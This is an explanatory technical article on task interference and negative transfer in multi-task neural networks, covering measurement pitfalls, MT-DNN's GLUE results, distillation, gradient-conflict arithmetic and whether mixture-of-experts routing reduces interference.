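# Interference between tasks in shared-parameter models, and whether sparse expert routing reduces it

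## What is interference between tasks, and how is it measured?

Interference between tasks is the harm that training a machine-learning model on some tasks does to its performance on another. It arises when tasks share weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, because a change that helps one task may not help another. Interference is a natural concern in large language models, which may use a single set of weights to translate, write code and answer questions in dozens of languages. Mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network, may reduce interference, but it is hard to tell whether they do or are simply better models.

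### Tasks, losses and shared weights

A task is a kind of problem with its own examples and correct answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive or translating English into French. During training, the model makes predictions on the examples, and a formula called the loss scores the predictions with a single number, which is lower when they are better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps against the gradient, each of which should lower the loss a little.

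The traditional design for handling several tasks at once has a shared encoder, which turns the input text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each task, called a head, which turns those numbers into an answer. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, write the encoder's gradient as the sum of all the tasks' gradients, while each head receives only its own task's gradient. Every task can therefore change every weight in the encoder. This is called hard parameter sharing, in which all tasks use and update the same weights in the body of the network and have at most a small output layer of their own. Text-to-text models go further and drop the heads. They express every answer as text, and an instruction in the input identifies the task.

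Models share parameters between tasks because learning one task can improve performance on another. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, made the classic case for this with small networks, one of which learned to steer a simulated vehicle from a single row of 32 pixels. Caruana trained the same hidden layer on eight further tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, by adding target outputs for the same images. The steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best of four sizes of network that learned steering alone.

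To check that the content of those answers mattered, Caruana shuffled them among the training examples, which broke their connection with the images but changed nothing else. Performance fell back to about the single-task level. Caruana argues that related tasks help each other because they often need the same intermediate feature. That feature can be learned more accurately from two noisy training signals than from one, and a feature that is hard to discover from one task may be easy to discover from another.

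Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that one model is also easier to maintain and serve than twenty. This is a reason to share a model even if no task gains anything from the others.

### Help and harm in the same model

Caruana's experiments already contained hints of the opposite effect. Learning to predict a robot's sensor readings at several distances together, rather than separately, reduced the error at 8 metres from 0.183 to 0.165 but raised it slightly at 1 metre, from 0.074 to 0.076. The increase at 1 metre was not statistically significant.

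*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports the same mixed outcome for language models. It compares separate and joint reinforcement learning in five domains, starting from a model with 4 billion parameters. The jointly trained model scored 73.39 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.42 for the model trained only on mathematics. But it scored 63.21 on a version of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.00 for the model trained only on coding.

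Tasks can both help and harm each other because they overlap only in part. The network can store information that two tasks share once and use it for both, but information that only one task needs takes up capacity the other could use. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) expresses this as an inequality in which the total predictive information that one shared representation can supply, summed over tasks, is at most its capacity plus the redundancy among the tasks' labels. This total can therefore exceed the representation's capacity when tasks are strongly correlated, but can exceed it by little, if at all, when they are weakly related.

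Interference is the harm that training on other tasks does to a task. Negative transfer occurs when a task does worse in a jointly trained model than in a comparable model trained on that task alone. If training on other tasks adds 3 points to a task's score through helpful effects and removes 2 through harmful ones, the joint model scores 1 point higher than the single-task model, so there is interference but no negative transfer. Many papers use either term for the net effect.

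### Joint model against single-task model

The basic way to measure interference is to train the model twice, once on everything and once on the task of interest alone, and compare the results on that task. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard form of this comparison, the negative transfer gap, which is a method's test error when it uses the other data minus its test error when it doesn't. A positive gap means negative transfer.

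For translation, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, use a relative version with the opposite sign:

(loss of the single-pair model − loss of the joint model) ÷ loss of the single-pair model

If a model trained only on English-to-Spanish translation has a loss of 2.0 and the joint model has a loss of 2.1 on the same pair, the score is −0.05, meaning the joint model's loss is 5% higher. Shaham and colleagues call negative values interference and positive values synergy. The score measures net transfer, and neither formula measures the help and harm separately.

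The comparison sounds simple, but it goes wrong in several ways.

A benchmark average can rise while scores on some tasks fall. Mueller and colleagues trained a shared encoder on nine language tasks from the DecaNLP collection. The nine scores average 57.3 for the separate models and 59.0 for the joint one, yet translation fell from 23.55 to 21.77 and database query generation from 60.28 to 57.25. Averages can also hide losses on individual languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and used 1.92 times the original computation, which was enough to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those languages still did worse than before. The weights in the average matter too. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of three training methods changed with the relative importance of French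 and Chinese in the final score.

Poor tuning distorts comparisons between single-task and joint models. Joint training looks harmless if the single-task model is poorly tuned, while a poorly tuned joint model makes interference look severe or a new remedy look effective. Xin and colleagues estimated the size of this problem for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Searching only three widely spaced learning rates produced 6 to 7 times as much variation in results (measured by standard deviation) as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds, the usual precaution, would miss most of this variation.

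Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, likewise found that adding up the task losses, with ordinary regularization, matched or beat more complex methods for reconciling tasks. Shaham and colleagues suspect that poor settings also explain some earlier reports of severe interference in translation.

The measured gap between joint and single-task training also depends on how long the single-task baselines are trained. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model was trained for 1,000 steps over all five domains. It beat single-domain models trained for 200 steps each, a similar total budget, by an average of 4.15 points over nine benchmarks. Its lead was about 1 point when the single-domain models were trained for 400 steps each.

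Measuring interference at a single point in training can mislead, because the effect of joint training can change from a benefit to a penalty as the model sees more data. In the largest models that Dag and colleagues used for this comparison, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss on 12 of them than training on those 12 alone, with the same amount of text per language. Later in training, it gave a higher loss. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) recommends comparing whole learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of data, and reports that they detect the effects of joint training better.

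Many systems train on all tasks together and then fine-tune on each task separately, as did MT-DNN, an early joint model for language understanding. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from interference and so hide it from the final score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, reports scores for each stage. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning scored 83.28. Joint training on GLUE, translation, summarization and other tasks scored 81.42, and fine-tuning afterward raised the score to 83.11. On the harder SuperGLUE collection, the scores in the same order were 71.36, 67.30 and 71.03.

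Someone who saw only the fine-tuned scores would conclude that joint training cost almost nothing. That is a fair conclusion for a user who can keep a separate copy of the weights for each benchmark, but it says little about one model that has to do everything. (In these experiments GLUE itself counted as one task, so harm among the GLUE tasks does not show up at all.)

### The added-task test for expert models

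Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, usually feed-forward blocks. Only a few of them process each token (a word or piece of a word), and a router, which is a small network or a rule, chooses which ones. A model with such layers is called sparse, while a dense model uses all its weights on every input.

Sparse expert routing may reduce interference if different tasks use different experts and so stop overwriting each other's weights. But experts also add many weights, which may improve the model even on a single task. Better performance than a dense model on a mixture of tasks is therefore not enough to show that a sparse model has less interference. A better test is whether adding tasks harms the sparse model's performance less than the dense model's.

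An invented example shows the difference. Both models learn a small set of tasks, and then fresh copies of them learn a larger set. All scores are for the original tasks.

| | Original tasks only | With added tasks | Cost of adding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Sparse model | 82 | 81 | 1 |
| Lead of the sparse model | 2 | 3 | |

The sparse model ends 3 points ahead, but it was already 2 points ahead before any tasks were added. Only the remaining point, the difference between the two models' drops in score, reflects reduced interference. A paper that reported only the middle column might credit all 3 points to the separation of tasks. Attributing even the one point to reduced interference assumes that the added tasks help both models equally. Each drop is a net figure, so the sparse model could show the same drop if it had just as much interference as the other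 model but got more help from the new tasks.

The test requires at least four properly tuned training runs, and the original tasks must receive the same amount of training before and after the expansion. Otherwise, performance on them may drop merely because the new tasks took up part of the training time. When the original set contains just one task, the test becomes the single-task comparison, run once for each kind of model.

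Dag and colleagues ran this test with languages in place of tasks. They measured the loss on the same 12 languages in models that learned either those 12 or 200, with equal amounts of text for each of the original 12. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the average loss by 0.0796 in the dense models and by 0.0135 in models with 32 experts, an 83% smaller increase. This is much better evidence about interference than a lead on a leaderboard would be, but it doesn't show why the increase was smaller, because the models with 32 experts also had far more weights.

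### Equal computation or equal size

A sparse model's size can be measured by its active parameters, which are the weights it uses for one token, or by its stored parameters, which are all its weights. A dense model matched to either count is a natural comparison.

Matching the active parameters gives the sparse and dense models about the same computation per token. Dag and colleagues made this choice, which suits an engineer who wants to know how much experts help at a given amount of computation. It cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of storing more parameters. Matching the stored parameters instead removes the sparse model's storage advantage, but the dense model then does much more computation per token.

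Whether an expert model outperforms a dense model can depend on whether the two are matched by computation or by stored parameters. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small expert model overtook a dense model of equal computation after about 10,000 training steps. A dense model with the same 84.7 million stored parameters beat every expert variant, but it used about 93 times as much active computation. Neither result is surprising, and neither concerns interference, because the experiments didn't add tasks.

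Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tried to equalize more factors at once: stored parameters, total training computation and the amount of distinct training text. A sparse model does less computation per token, so it can process more tokens for the same total, and Li and colleagues supplied the additional tokens by letting it reread its data. They also tuned the dense models. Under these conditions, sparse models could outperform dense ones, and they did best when about 20% of their weights were active. The general advantage of experts therefore need not come from extra storage or computation. However, the study did not vary the number of tasks, and its result corresponds to a single column of the table above.

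The most informative way to study interference would be to run the added-task test on a sparse model and a dense model of equal stored size. If the dense model lost as little as the sparse one, capacity alone would be enough to explain the result. If the sparse model still lost less, while using less computation per token, the separation of tasks would be the more likely cause. Capacity is a plausible explanation, since Dag and colleagues found that increasing the model's active parameters also reduced the penalty for adding languages, though it required more computation on every token.

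## What happened when MT-DNN trained all the GLUE tasks in one encoder?

Microsoft researchers released MT-DNN in 2019. It learned nine language tasks in one shared encoder and scored higher on average than separate models for each task. Scores rose 9 points on one small task but fell slightly on a few others. Its developers rightly presented MT-DNN as a success, so it is at least as good an example of helpful transfer as of interference.

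### The GLUE tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks from existing datasets into one benchmark, *GLUE*. They included tasks with little training data to favor models that apply what they learn on one task to another.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 393,000 |
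| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 7,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
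| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 |

MNLI and RTE are almost the same task, but MNLI has 157 times as many examples. The overall GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so RTE counts as much as MNLI.

GLUE no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured in *Human vs. Muppet* for non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and built a harder successor.

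Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its apparent ceiling. GLUE looks close to saturated today, even for fairly small models. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list scores of 90.4, 90.8 and 91.0 for the three best encoders with up to 500 million parameters. Researchers still report GLUE for such encoders, partly to compare new models with old ones, as *NeoBERT* (2025) explains. Saturation is less of a concern for results from early 2019, when scores were several points lower.

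### One encoder, one task per update

MT-DNN starts from BERT, an encoder that Google researchers pre-trained on large amounts of unlabeled text, mainly by having it predict hidden words. Researchers usually made a copy of BERT for each task, added an output layer and fine-tuned each copy separately. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) added a joint stage, training one copy of BERT-large, which has about 344 million parameters, on all nine GLUE tasks.

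Each task has its own output layer above the encoder. For CoLA and SST-2, this is a single matrix that turns the encoder's summary of the sentence into a probability for each answer. Tasks such as MNLI and RTE use a small network that compares the two sentences in several steps. For QNLI, the model learns to rank the sentence that contains the answer above the others, instead of classifying each sentence separately.

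The joint stage works as follows:

1. Divide each task's data into mini-batches of 32 examples, so that no mini-batch mixes tasks.
2. Pool the mini-batches from all the tasks and shuffle them.
3. Take the next mini-batch and compute the loss for its task.
4. Adjust the encoder and that task's output layer to lower this loss, then go back to step 3.

Training makes at most five passes over the pooled data, so each task's share of the updates equals its share of the data. Based on the sizes in the table, MNLI, QQP and QNLI account for about 91% of the updates, CoLA for about one in 110 and RTE for about one in 380. Each update uses data from only one task and doesn't account for its effect on the others. After a CoLA update, perhaps a hundred updates for other tasks change the encoder before the next CoLA update.

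After joint training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task, so only the scores from before this step come from a single encoder shared across all the tasks.

### Reading the test scores

Liu and colleagues report these scores on GLUE's private test data. Where a task has two figures, GLUE averages them.

| Task | BERT-large, one copy per task | MT-DNN before fine-tuning | MT-DNN after fine-tuning |
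|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.7 / 85.9 | 86.5 / 85.8 | 86.7 / 86.0 |
| QQP | 72.1 / 89.3 | 72.7 / 89.6 | 72.7 / 89.6 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| CoLA | 60.5 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| STS-B | 87.6 / 86.5 | 89.5 / 88.8 | 89.5 / 88.8 |
| MRPC | 89.3 / 85.4 | 90.1 / 86.4 | 91.1 / 88.2 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| GLUE score | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |

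(The WNLI scores are identical because no system at the time could beat always giving the most common answer.)

Before fine-tuning, MT-DNN's scores on the nine tasks add up to 10.8 points more than BERT's, but 9.0 of those points come from RTE. The other eight tasks gain only about 0.2 points on average. Among them, the small tasks STS-B and MRPC improve by about 2 points and 1 point.

Scores fell on three tasks, by 1.6 points on CoLA, 0.3 on SST-2, and 0.2 and 0.1 on MNLI's two test sets. The paper's text mentions only the loss on CoLA. Liu and colleagues explain that CoLA has little data and that judging grammar is unlike anything else in GLUE. Training on the other tasks therefore helps little, and the joint model fits CoLA poorly.

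Fine-tuning reversed the losses. CoLA rose to 62.5 (2 points above BERT), SST-2 rose to 95.6, and MNLI returned to BERT's level. Joint training may therefore have made the encoder a better starting point for CoLA, even though it lowered the CoLA score before fine-tuning. T5 later showed a similar recovery after fine-tuning.

The earliest GLUE results show the same pattern, with larger losses. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, on the GLUE tasks separately and jointly with identical settings. For their best design, joint training raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.0 and RTE from 50.4 to 58.9, but lowered MNLI from 76.9 to 74.1. The joint models also did worse on a separate set of difficult inference examples, and Wang and colleagues suspected "some destructive interference between MNLI and the other tasks". Part of the gap may come from how they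 chose among three runs, because they could pick the best single-task run for each task but had to pick one joint run for all tasks.

### How much of the pattern is real?

MT-DNN differs from BERT in both its joint training and its more elaborate output layers for some tasks. To separate the effects, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with MT-DNN's output layers on single tasks. On the development data, which researchers use to check models before the final test, RTE accuracy was 71.1 for BERT, 72.0 with the new output layer and 83.4 for the fine-tuned MT-DNN. Nearly all of the RTE gain therefore came from joint training. On the first MNLI set, the new output layer alone added 0.3 points, so the comparison with BERT may slightly understate how much joint training lowered MNLI accuracy. This control did not cover CoLA or SST-2, but MT-DNN's output layers for those tasks are simple.

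Chance is a bigger problem, because the test table gives only one result for each model and some of the differences are tiny. The drop on SST-2 is about five of 1,800 test sentences.

In *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2019) measured how much such scores vary. They trained BERT-large at least 20 times for each method and reported the median score on the development data. For joint models, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1 point on CoLA, RTE and MRPC, and for single-task models it was larger. A 1.6-point drop on CoLA could therefore easily be chance, while a 9-point gain on RTE is too large to be chance.

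Clark and colleagues' medians confirm the RTE gain, from 70.4 to 82.1, but show almost no other effect of joint training. CoLA fell from 60.6 to 60.3 and MNLI from 86.6 to 86.5, and no other task moved by more than 0.2. Without RTE, the average of the remaining seven tasks was about 86.0 for the separate models and 85.9 for the joint one. Their training differed slightly from MT-DNN's, in that they trained for longer and sampled tasks in proportion to their size raised to the power 0.75. This sampling draws about 44 MNLI examples for every RTE example, instead of 157.

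The small changes do not always go in the same direction. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared single-task and joint BERT models on five GLUE tasks, and the joint model scored higher on all five. MNLI rose from 84.5 to 85.3, and RTE from 63.5 to 79.1. The comparison did not include CoLA.

On this evidence, joint training on GLUE helped RTE a lot and may have hurt CoLA a little. The MT-DNN results alone are not good evidence that it hurt SST-2 or MNLI.

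### Where RTE's gain comes from

Clark and colleagues also varied which tasks accompanied RTE. These models learned partly from the outputs of other models, a method described below.

| Training tasks | RTE score |
|---|---|
| RTE alone | 70.0 |
| RTE with QQP, CoLA and SST-2 | 75.1 |
| RTE with MNLI | 83.4 |
| All GLUE tasks | 82.8 |

Most of RTE's gain comes from MNLI, which is nearly the same task with far more data. Even the unrelated tasks add 5 points, probably because the extra data makes it harder for the model to memorize RTE's 2,500 examples. Adding the rest of GLUE to RTE and MNLI lowers RTE's score by a small but statistically significant 0.6 points. This may be interference, though RTE also gets a smaller share of the updates when there are more tasks. Clark and colleagues suggest that MNLI is already large enough to prevent memorization, which would explain why the other tasks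 don't help, but not why they lower the score.

The benefit extends to tasks outside GLUE. Liu and colleagues adapted MT-DNN and BERT to SciTail, a collection of inference questions about science. With only 23 training examples, MT-DNN reached 81.9% accuracy and BERT 51.2%, averaged over five random samples. With all 23,596 examples, the gap shrank to 1.4 points (95.7% against 94.3%). SciTail resembles MNLI, so these results show only how well joint training carries over to a similar task.

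Researchers now often get this benefit by training on the tasks one after another. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) start fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B from a model they have already adapted to MNLI. RTE still benefits from training on MNLI, but no single set of weights has to perform well on every task.

### Learning from teachers

Two follow-ups improved joint training without enlarging the model. Both used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of one or more teacher models. If a teacher gives a sentence a 70% chance of being positive, the student learns to give a similar probability instead of learning only the label "positive". The probabilities contain information that the labels lack, such as which examples are ambiguous.

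In *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) built an ensemble teacher for each of MNLI, QQP, QNLI and RTE by averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned MT-DNNs. They then trained a single MT-DNN on all the GLUE tasks. For the four tasks with teachers, the loss was the average of the loss on the correct labels and the loss on the teacher's probabilities.

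After fine-tuning on each task, the student scored 83.7 on GLUE. The paper compares this with an MT-DNN entry that scored 82.2, but the gain over the 82.7 in the table above is only 1 point. CoLA rose from 61.5 in the 82.2 entry to 65.4, although CoLA had no teacher. Better targets for other tasks may have improved the shared encoder for CoLA too. However, these are again single test results, and they come from separate encoders because of the final fine-tuning.

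Clark and colleagues avoided that last complication by testing one joint model without any later fine-tuning. They first trained a single-task teacher for each task, with the same architecture and size as the student. The student's target for each example was a mixture:

λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × teacher's output

The weight λ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the student begins by copying its teachers and ends by learning from the correct answers, which lets it surpass the teachers. When λ stayed at 0 throughout, the distilled model did no better than ordinary joint training.

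| | Separate models | Joint model | Separate models, distilled | Joint model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.6 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| MNLI | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| STS-B | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| RTE | 70.4 | 82.1 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| Average of eight tasks | 84.0 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.0 |

The distilled joint model matched or beat the distilled separate models on every task except STS-B, so on the other tasks one encoder could replace eight separate ones with no sign of negative transfer. Later fine-tuning on each task added only 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary joint model, so less interference remained for fine-tuning to correct.

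### Was the encoder too small?

Interference may occur because the encoder lacks the capacity to serve all its tasks. Fine-tuning restores performance on CoLA without enlarging the encoder, but this is little evidence either way. A fine-tuned copy can use all its weights for CoLA at the expense of the other tasks, so we would expect this improvement if capacity were short.

Distillation is better evidence, because the student still has to do every task. The student has the same number of weights as the ordinary joint model, yet it scores higher on seven of the eight tasks. The same encoder can therefore reach a better solution than ordinary joint training found, so capacity cannot have been the only limit on the joint model's scores.

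Distillation raised the average by 0.5 points for the joint model, but it also raised the average by 0.3 points for the separate models, which were each trained on one task. Only the remaining 0.2 points could reflect a problem specific to joint training, so it is less clear how much the gain explains about interference.

In a more recent experiment with a similar result, Park and colleagues treated two forms of BERT-style pre-training as separate tasks, one hiding 5% of the words and the other 50%. Hiding few words produces encoders that are better at classification, including GLUE, while hiding many makes them better at searching for documents. An encoder trained on both with a shared output layer scored 88.9 on GLUE and 44.7 on BEIR, a document-search benchmark. Giving each form its own output layer raised the scores to 89.4 and 45.1, about as good as the best results from encoders trained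 at a single hiding rate (89.5 and 45.0). The encoder was no larger, so at least some of the conflict seems to have come from the shared output layer.

These results don't rule out limited capacity as a cause of interference in other settings. GLUE has fewer than a million training examples, and several of its tasks overlap heavily. An encoder with enough capacity for GLUE could still have too little for hundreds of languages.

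## How can one task's update harm another in shared layers?

Updating MT-DNN's shared encoder for one task may raise or lower the loss on another task, such as CoLA. If the step is small, the gradients of the two tasks predict which will happen.

### The effect of one small step

Suppose that tasks A and B share some weights, and that g_A and g_B are the gradients of their losses for those weights. An update for B changes the weights by −s × g_B, where s is the step size. To estimate the effect on A, multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which A's loss responds to that weight, and add up the results:

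change in A's loss ≈ −s × (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. If the inner product is positive, B's update also lowers A's loss. If it is negative, B's update raises A's loss, and the two tasks have a gradient conflict. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of languages. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which depends only on their directions and ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

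Suppose tasks A and B share two weights, and their loss gradients are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1). Slightly decreasing the second weight lowers both losses, but slightly decreasing the first lowers A's loss and raises B's. The inner product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, and their cosine similarity is about −0.45.

| Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
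|---|---|---|
| A's alone, (3, 1) | −10s | +2s |
| B's alone, (−1, 1) | +2s | −2s |
| The sum, (2, 2) | −8s | 0 |

The summed step lowers A's loss by 8s and leaves B's unchanged, whereas a step for B alone would have lowered B's loss by 2s. Because the inner product is the same in both directions, the conflict reduces each task's progress by 2s, which is a fifth of what A would have made alone and all of what B would have made.

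Training on one task at a time, as MT-DNN does, doesn't prevent one task's update from harming another. If the steps are small, an update for task A followed by an update for task B has nearly the same effect as a single step that adds the two updates together.

### Direction, size and curvature

The combined loss in the example still falls by 8s. A small enough descent step using the summed gradient always lowers it, unless that gradient is zero. For this reason, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflicting directions do no harm on their own. They propose that serious damage occurs when the gradients also differ greatly in size and curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient.

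When two tasks conflict, the sizes of their gradients determine which one the update harms. Suppose A's gradient doubles to (6, 2), which leaves the cosine at −0.45. The summed gradient is now (5, 3), and the step raises B's loss by 2s instead of leaving it unchanged. In general, when the cosine is negative, the summed step harms B if the length of A's gradient times the absolute value of the cosine exceeds the length of B's gradient. A gradient may be large only because the task's loss has a larger scale or because the model has not yet learned the task, so the task with the larger gradient is not necessarily the more important one.

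There is some evidence that the size of gradients matters more than their direction. Elich and Kirchdorfer (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, compared joint training with single-task training in computer vision. They found no evidence that opposed gradient directions are a problem specific to joint training, and identified differences in gradient size as the main distinction between the two.

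Curvature makes the first-order estimate too optimistic. If both losses curve upward along the summed step (2, 2) with a curvature of 10, the change in each loss grows by ½ × 10 × 8 × s², or 40s², where s is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, A's loss changes by −0.076 and B's by +0.004, close to the first-order estimate. With a step size of 0.1, A's loss falls by only 0.4 instead of 0.8, and B's rises by 0.4 instead of staying level, so the combined loss doesn't improve. A smaller step would avoid this, but it would slow learning in directions where the curvature is low.

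Yu and colleagues illustrate the combination with an artificial problem with two weights. Each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley, and the best joint solutions lie where the valleys meet. Adam, a common optimizer, reached one task's valley and stalled there. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes a similar failure from two starting points in its own example. One task's gradient dominated the other's, so the weights jumped back and forth between the valley's steep walls and made no progress along its floor.

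There is less evidence from real networks. Yu and colleagues trained a network on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button, and examined the first 100 training iterations. Curvature was positive and rose throughout. Until the model trained with PCGrad began to learn the second task, when the gradients conflicted, the conflict was usually strong relative to the difference in their sizes. Such conflicts then became less common. This fits the theory, but the order of events doesn't establish the cause, since progress on the second task would itself change the gradients.

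### Conflict on the way and conflict at the end

Two tasks whose gradients conflict at one moment in training may still share a perfect solution, or they may have no good joint solution at all. Those gradients alone, like the vectors in the example, are not enough to tell which is the case.

Let the two weights be x and y, starting at x = 0 and y = 1. Suppose A's loss is ½(3x + y)² and B's is ½(y − x)². Both losses start at 0.5, and their gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), as before. Both losses are zero at x = 0, y = 0, so the conflict is temporary and joint training can eventually solve both tasks.

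Suppose instead that A's loss is half the squared distance from the point (−3, 0), and B's is half the squared distance from (1, 0). The gradients at the starting point are again (3, 1) and (−1, 1), but no setting of the weights minimizes both losses. The combined loss is lowest halfway between the two points, at (−1, 0). Moving there lowers A's loss from 5 to 2 but raises B's from 1 to 2.

Longer training or better-chosen steps may help with a conflict on the way to a shared solution, but they can't remove one that remains at the end. The end point (−1, 0) is Pareto optimal, so no change to the model's parameters can lower one task's loss without raising another's. Changing the weight of each task in the combined loss would only move the harm from one task to the other. Lowering both losses requires a different model, such as one with separate parameters for each task.

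This also makes cosines hard to interpret late in training. At the minimum of the combined loss, the two gradients must cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. At (−1, 0), for instance, the gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The cosine would be −1 even if each task were very close to its own best result, so it doesn't measure how much the tasks have lost by sharing weights. Measuring that requires a comparison with single-task models.

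### Why conflict is hard to measure

Training estimates each task's gradient from a mini-batch, so the estimate contains noise. If the noise is independent between tasks, it doesn't change the inner product of their gradients on average. But it makes both measured gradients longer, which pulls the cosine between them toward zero and can make a real conflict look negligible. When the noise is three times as long as the true gradient for both tasks, a true cosine of −0.45 is measured as roughly −0.045.

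Noise can also inflate the number of conflicts by flipping the sign of individual measurements. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on eight languages and counted the training steps in which at least one pair of languages had a negative cosine. Eight languages form 28 pairs, so if each pair independently had a 5% chance of a negative cosine, 76% of steps would count as conflicting. The average cosines are easier to interpret. They stayed mostly positive in Qwen3-8B-Base, which starts with strong multilingual skills, but varied widely and often became negative in the weaker Llama-3-8B.

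Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-X*, correct for noise more carefully. They average each gradient over more than 60 mini-batches, or 2 million tokens in total. They then measure the cosine between the text and image gradients, and the cosine between the gradients for two random halves of the mixed data. Their conflict score is the second cosine minus the first. If the random halves have a cosine of 0.9 and text and images have a cosine of 0.5, the score is 0.4. A positive score therefore means that the text and image gradients agree less than the gradients for the random halves do, but the inner product of the text and image gradients may still be positive.

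Hao and colleagues also used this measure to compare kinds of text. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.13 between code and mathematics and 0.38 between code and wiki text. Code and mathematics had the lowest score in all five models tested, which fits the common finding that training on one helps with the other.

Definitions of conflict differ too. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare when training large language models, where the gradients of different tasks are typically aligned or close to perpendicular. But it counts a conflict only if a task's gradient opposes the combined gradient. If tasks A and B have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1), B's inner product with their sum is zero, so this would not count as a conflict even though B makes no progress.

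Another approach is to count the weights on which gradients have opposite signs. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) did this for different phrasings of the same task in Llama 3.2-1B. The average cosine between phrasings was 0.54, yet at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compared different tasks and found opposite signs on only a small fraction of weights. The gap probably reflects how each work counts, since two wordings of one question are unlikely to conflict more than two different tasks. Sadrieh counts a weight if any two phrasings have gradients of opposite sign, however small those gradients are. With five phrasings and random signs, 94% of weights would be counted.

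Adam adds a further complication because it doesn't step straight along the gradient. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Weights that have recently had large gradients therefore move less than the gradient alone would suggest.

This rescaling can make an update lower another task's loss when it would otherwise have raised it. In the original example, the first weight contributes −3 to the inner product and the second contributes +1. Suppose recent gradients were four times as large on the first weight as on the second, so Adam divides them by 4 and 1. The contributions become −0.75 and +1, and B's update now lowers A's loss, even though the cosine between the gradients is still −0.45.

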